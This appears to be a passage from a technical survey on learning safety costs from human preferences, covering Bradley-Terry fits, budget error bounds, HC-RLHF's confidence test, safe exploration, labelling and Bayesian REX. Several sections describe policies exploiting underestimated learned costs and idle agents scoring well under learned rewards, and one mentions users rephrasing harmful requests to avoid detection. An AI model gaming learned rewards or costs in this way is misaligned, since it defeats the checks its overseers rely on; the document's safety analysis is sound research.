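Summed over the six pairs of runs, the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.42 for v, 0.33 for v²/8 and 0.88 for 8√(v/8). It is lowest for v²/8 mainly because that cost spreads the runs furthest apart, so the difference in loss is not evidence about danger.

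### What choice frequencies could add

Repeated choices would be more informative, because Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons can show how much two values differ, while error-free ones show only which is larger. Suppose many people compare the runs at 6 and 8. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 88% of them would call the slower run safer if the cost is v, 97% if it is v²/8, and 74% if it is 8√(v/8). With enough answers, a learner could tell the three cost functions apart.

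This works only if people make mistakes the way the formula assumes. Suppose the true cost is v²/8, but one answer in ten is random. Then only 92% of people will choose the slower run, and the formula will convert this into a gap of 2.5 instead of 3.5. The fitted cost will rise too slowly near the fastest demonstration, so the estimated speed limit will be too high.

Even exact frequencies determine the cost only at the speeds that people compared. Suppose the robot's wheels lose their grip above 8.5, and the true cost equals v up to that speed but then jumps to 30. This cost predicts the same choices among the four runs as a cost that equals v at every speed. To place the limit at 10, the learner has to assume that the curve continues smoothly. PBICRL had the same problem, because every limit beyond the furthest demonstration has the same likelihood.

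### When every demonstration is unsafe

The shape of the cost matters just as much below the slowest demonstration. Suppose the robot moves to a crowded hospital corridor, where the budget is only 0.4. All four runs are over budget under all three costs, so the robot has to be safer than its safest demonstration. The speed limit is 0.4 if the cost is v, 1.8 if it is v²/8, and 0.02, or 20 metres an hour, if it is 8√(v/8). If the learner chooses 1.8 and the true cost is the third one, the robot's cost will be 3.8, more than nine times the budget.

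A designer cannot make the learned cost cautious both above and below the demonstrated speeds by always preferring one kind of curve. The cost v²/8 gives the lowest speed limit when the limit lies above those speeds, but the highest when it lies below them.

Doubt about the boundary is also easier to handle when every demonstration is safe, because the robot can stay at or below 8. The convex hull that Lindner and colleagues construct extends this option to mixtures of demonstrated policies. When every demonstration is unsafe, copying any of them breaks the rule. The robot could stop altogether, but stopping in a hospital corridor may itself be a hazard.

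### How far a policy can exceed its budget

The size of a possible violation depends on the error in the learned cost. Let ĉ(s) be the learned cost of state s and c(s) = ĉ(s) + ε(s) the true cost. As in Theorem 1 of the D-REX paper, ‖ε‖∞ is the largest absolute error in any state. Write Ĵ_C(π) for the expected discounted total of the learned cost under a policy π, and J_C(π) for the true total. Then

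J_C(π) = Ĵ_C(π) + E_π[Σ γ^t ε(s_t)].

If the policy stays within the learned budget, the first term on the right is at most d. The error at each step is at most ‖ε‖∞, and the discount factors add up to 1/(1 − γ). Therefore

J_C(π) ≤ d + ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ).

This bound is simpler than the condition Brown and colleagues prove for rewards. Their proof compares the learned policy with the optimal one, so the reward error counts twice and the difference between the two policies' feature counts adds another term. The budget bound involves only one policy and holds however that policy was trained. It also cannot be improved without more information, because if the learned cost is too low by ‖ε‖∞ in every state, a policy that uses the whole learned budget has a true cost exactly equal to the bound.

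For the legged robot, γ = 0.99, so 1/(1 − γ) = 100. A budget of 50 then allows an average cost of 0.5 per step. If the learned cost is wrong by at most 0.5 in any state, a policy that meets this budget under the learned cost could have a true cost as high as 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 100, twice the budget. In the earlier example, a reward error of 0.5 per step did not prevent the robot from outperforming its demonstrator.

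### Why a reward tolerates more error

The reward guarantee held despite that error because the average demonstration fell 250 short of the optimal return, while the error terms added up to 200. The worse the demonstrations are, the more reward error the guarantee can tolerate. If the three curves in the speed example were rewards instead of costs, choosing the wrong one would not matter for constant speeds, because going as fast as possible would maximize all three.

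A budget has no comparable margin for error. When risky behaviour earns more reward, reinforcement learning pushes the policy to use up the learned budget, so any underestimate of the safety cost becomes a violation. Training also tends to favour behaviour whose safety cost is underestimated, because it lets the policy collect more reward within the same budget. Errors matter less if approaching the limit earns no extra reward.

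The same contrast can arise within a single safety problem. Suppose the demonstrations in the example had an average true cost of 200. A policy within the learned budget has a true cost of at most 100, so it is certain to be safer than the demonstrations on average, even though it may exceed the budget by 50. This guarantee holds despite the error in the learned budget because the demonstrations' average cost is 150 above the budget.

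### Tightening the budget

A designer can create slack by training with a stricter budget,

d′ = d − ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ).

If the cost error in the example is at most 0.1 per step, a training budget of 40 guarantees a true cost of at most 50. If the error can reach 0.5 per step, the training budget must be zero, and only a policy with no learned cost would qualify. For larger errors the training budget is negative, and no policy can meet it if learned costs are never negative.

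The designer also needs to know the largest error, and measuring it requires the true cost, including in states that no demonstration reached. Choosing the margin by trial and error also requires the true cost. Li and colleagues could see which stricter budget worked in their robot task only because the simulator provided it.

Statistical tests can supply a margin automatically, but for a different kind of error. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, present HC-RLHF, which adds such a test to Safe RLHF. It first trains a language model under a deliberately strict version of the cost limit. It then scores the model's responses to m held-out prompts and computes an upper bound on their average cost,

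mean + t · s/√m,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and t depends on the accepted risk of error (about 1.28 for a 10% risk and a large m). If this bound is over the limit, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of a model.

For example, suppose the limit is 0 and a model's responses have an average learned cost of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 4. With 100 prompts, the upper bound is about 0.32 and the model fails. With 4,000 prompts, the bound is about −0.12 and the model passes. More prompts reduce the uncertainty about the average learned cost, but they don't correct the cost function. If the function underestimates harm by 0.5 on average, the true average is 0.3, which is over the limit even though the model passed.

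The limit is also poorly defined here. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost on comparisons alone, without the safe and unsafe labels that Safe RLHF uses. Adding a constant to the learned costs leaves those comparisons unchanged but could turn a pass into a failure. The constant could differ between prompts, because each comparison involves two responses to the same prompt.

In 30 trials with a limit of 0, every model that HC-RLHF returned met the limit on a large held-out set. In a further test with one run for each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all of them, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. Both tests used the learned cost to judge success, so they show that the method controls the learned cost. In a more independent check on 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response more harmless in 46% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 29%. This suggests that the learned cost tracks harm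 to some extent, but it is another comparison, so it can't show whether either model meets a limit.

The guarantee also depends on future prompts resembling the held-out ones. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful requests may become more common after deployment, or users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

A margin can instead vary with the robot's situation. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) checks each action before the robot takes it, adding the cost incurred so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking the action and then following a fallback policy. If the total is below the budget, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. For example, ignoring discounting, a robot that has used 30 of a budget of 50 may take an action only if its forecast cost is below 20.

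The paper proves that this rule keeps every training episode within the expected-cost budget with high probability. The proof requires a model of the environment whose stated uncertainty is accurate, and the rule needs a fallback policy cautious enough to finish within the budget. The rule also uses the costs the robot has incurred. If a learned function supplied those costs, an underestimate would affect both the running total and the forecast.

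### Labels on both sides of the limit

Safe and unsafe labels can locate a limit without assuming how steeply the cost rises. Suppose the true cost in the speed example is v, so the limit is 10. Labelling the four original runs would not help, because they are all safe under each of the three costs. But labelling a new run at 9 as safe rules out v²/8, which gives that run a cost of 10.1. Labelling a run at 11 as unsafe rules out 8√(v/8), which gives it a cost of only 9.4. The limit must then lie between 9 and 11, provided that going faster is never safer.

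The unsafe label requires a run that breaks the limit, which a simulator can supply without harm. With a physical robot, the designer could raise the speed in steps of 0.5, so that only the last run, at 10.5, is unsafe. This limits the harm if danger grows gradually with speed. But if the robot tips over at any speed above 10, even that run will cause an accident.

With several features, the boundary spans many combinations of feature values instead of a single point. Two labels might bracket the speed limit on a dry, straight path but give no information about the limit on a wet bend. Labels also classify individual runs, so they don't determine the average cost of a policy whose runs vary. PbCRL's dead zone was meant to reduce this problem.

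Collecting new labels during training makes it more likely that the labels cover the behaviour the policy has learned. A learner whose cost estimate starts as 8√(v/8) will drive at 12.5, receive an unsafe label and raise its estimate. One that starts with v²/8 will drive at 8.9, receive a safe label and lower its estimate, which allows it to go faster. Both learners approach the true limit, but they may cross it several times on the way. PbCRL's recalibration works in a similar way and brought the policy's cost within budget in two navigation tasks.

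The designer therefore needs someone to label runs throughout training and a setting where violations are acceptable. Small policy updates can reduce how far the robot goes past the limit between rounds of labeling, but they slow learning. New labels may also be too few when a policy can exploit many combinations of inputs, as in a preliminary test by Tien and colleagues where 50 rounds of new comparisons failed to produce good policies.

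### Many possible rewards (Bayesian REX)

Without new labels, a learner can still sample many reward functions to estimate how much uncertainty about the reward remains given the existing labels, as Bayesian REX does. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* makes this sampling fast enough for Atari games by freezing most of the reward network beforehand.

The network first learns to summarise a stack of game images as 64 numbers, φ(s). It trains on the ranking and four other tasks: predicting the player's action, the next state and the time between two states, and reconstructing the images. Bayesian REX then freezes this part of the network and treats the reward as a weighted sum of the 64 numbers, R(s) = w·φ(s). As in PBICRL, fixed features make each new set of weights quick to test.

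A random walk through the possible weights produces the samples. Drawing 100,000 of them from 66 comparisons took about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has to train a policy for each candidate reward, which takes more than ten hours per sample in these games.

To evaluate a policy, Bayesian REX records 100 games, averages the summed features and multiplies the result by every sampled w. This gives a range of possible returns, and the 5th percentile serves as a lower bound. If the samples represent the uncertainty correctly, the true return exceeds this bound with 95% probability. For a safety cost, a designer could similarly require the 95th percentile of the total cost to stay within the budget.

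In the speed example, suppose one third of the samples follow each of the three curves. The 95th percentile then comes from v²/8, so the robot may drive at up to 8.9, which meets the budget under all three. But a cost of v⁴/512 also fits the ranking and equals 8 at a speed of 8. If that is the true cost, the robot will incur a cost of 12.5 at the permitted speed. Sampling protects only against the costs that the samples include, and how much those costs vary beyond the demonstrations depends largely on the designer's choice of features and prior.

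The method works very well when the features are right and the demonstrations vary in quality. In 100 small grid worlds with four known features, the average shortfall from the optimal return fell from 1.796 with two ranked demonstrations to 0.006 with 20. When the only demonstrations were optimal ones, ranked above random behaviour, the shortfall was still 0.034 with 30 demonstrations, compared with 0.006 for standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

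With learned features, the lower bound can be badly wrong. It exposed an idle agent in Beam Rider, as described under T-REX, but not in Seaquest. There, an agent that did nothing for 99,994 steps scored 0 but had a lower bound of 842.5, while the best of four partly trained agents scored 887.6 but had a lower bound of only 25.3. The sampled rewards all had the same error. Adding one ranked recording of 3,000 idle steps reduced the idle agent's bound to −578.2, but someone first had to think of testing for idleness.

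Game length also distorted the method's lower bounds in Space Invaders. A person who hid behind a barrier and never fired scored 0 but received a lower bound of 39.0. A person who shot only the aliens in the second and fourth columns scored 315 and received 25.9. When both recordings stopped after 600 steps, the second player had the higher bound, 15.0 against 13.8.

Two other ways of estimating uncertainty also gave mixed results. An ensemble of five T-REX networks correctly gave the idle Seaquest agent a very low bound, but in Beam Rider it gave the best of four partly trained agents a lower bound than the worst. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network, gave the idle Seaquest agent the highest bound of any policy, 10,478.5.

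Even with a reliable percentile, a safety cost learned as in Bayesian REX would need safe and unsafe labels to show where the budget lies on its scale. Bayesian REX fixes the length of the weight vector at 1 so that the rewards share a common scale. Its bounds can therefore rank policies, but they are not in the game's units. In Beam Rider, for example, an agent that scored 2,586.7 had an average predicted return of 57.6.

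*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* states that its bounds are valid only if the features are good, the random walk has explored the possible weights well, and the preferences are accurate. It leaves detecting missing relevant features to future work.
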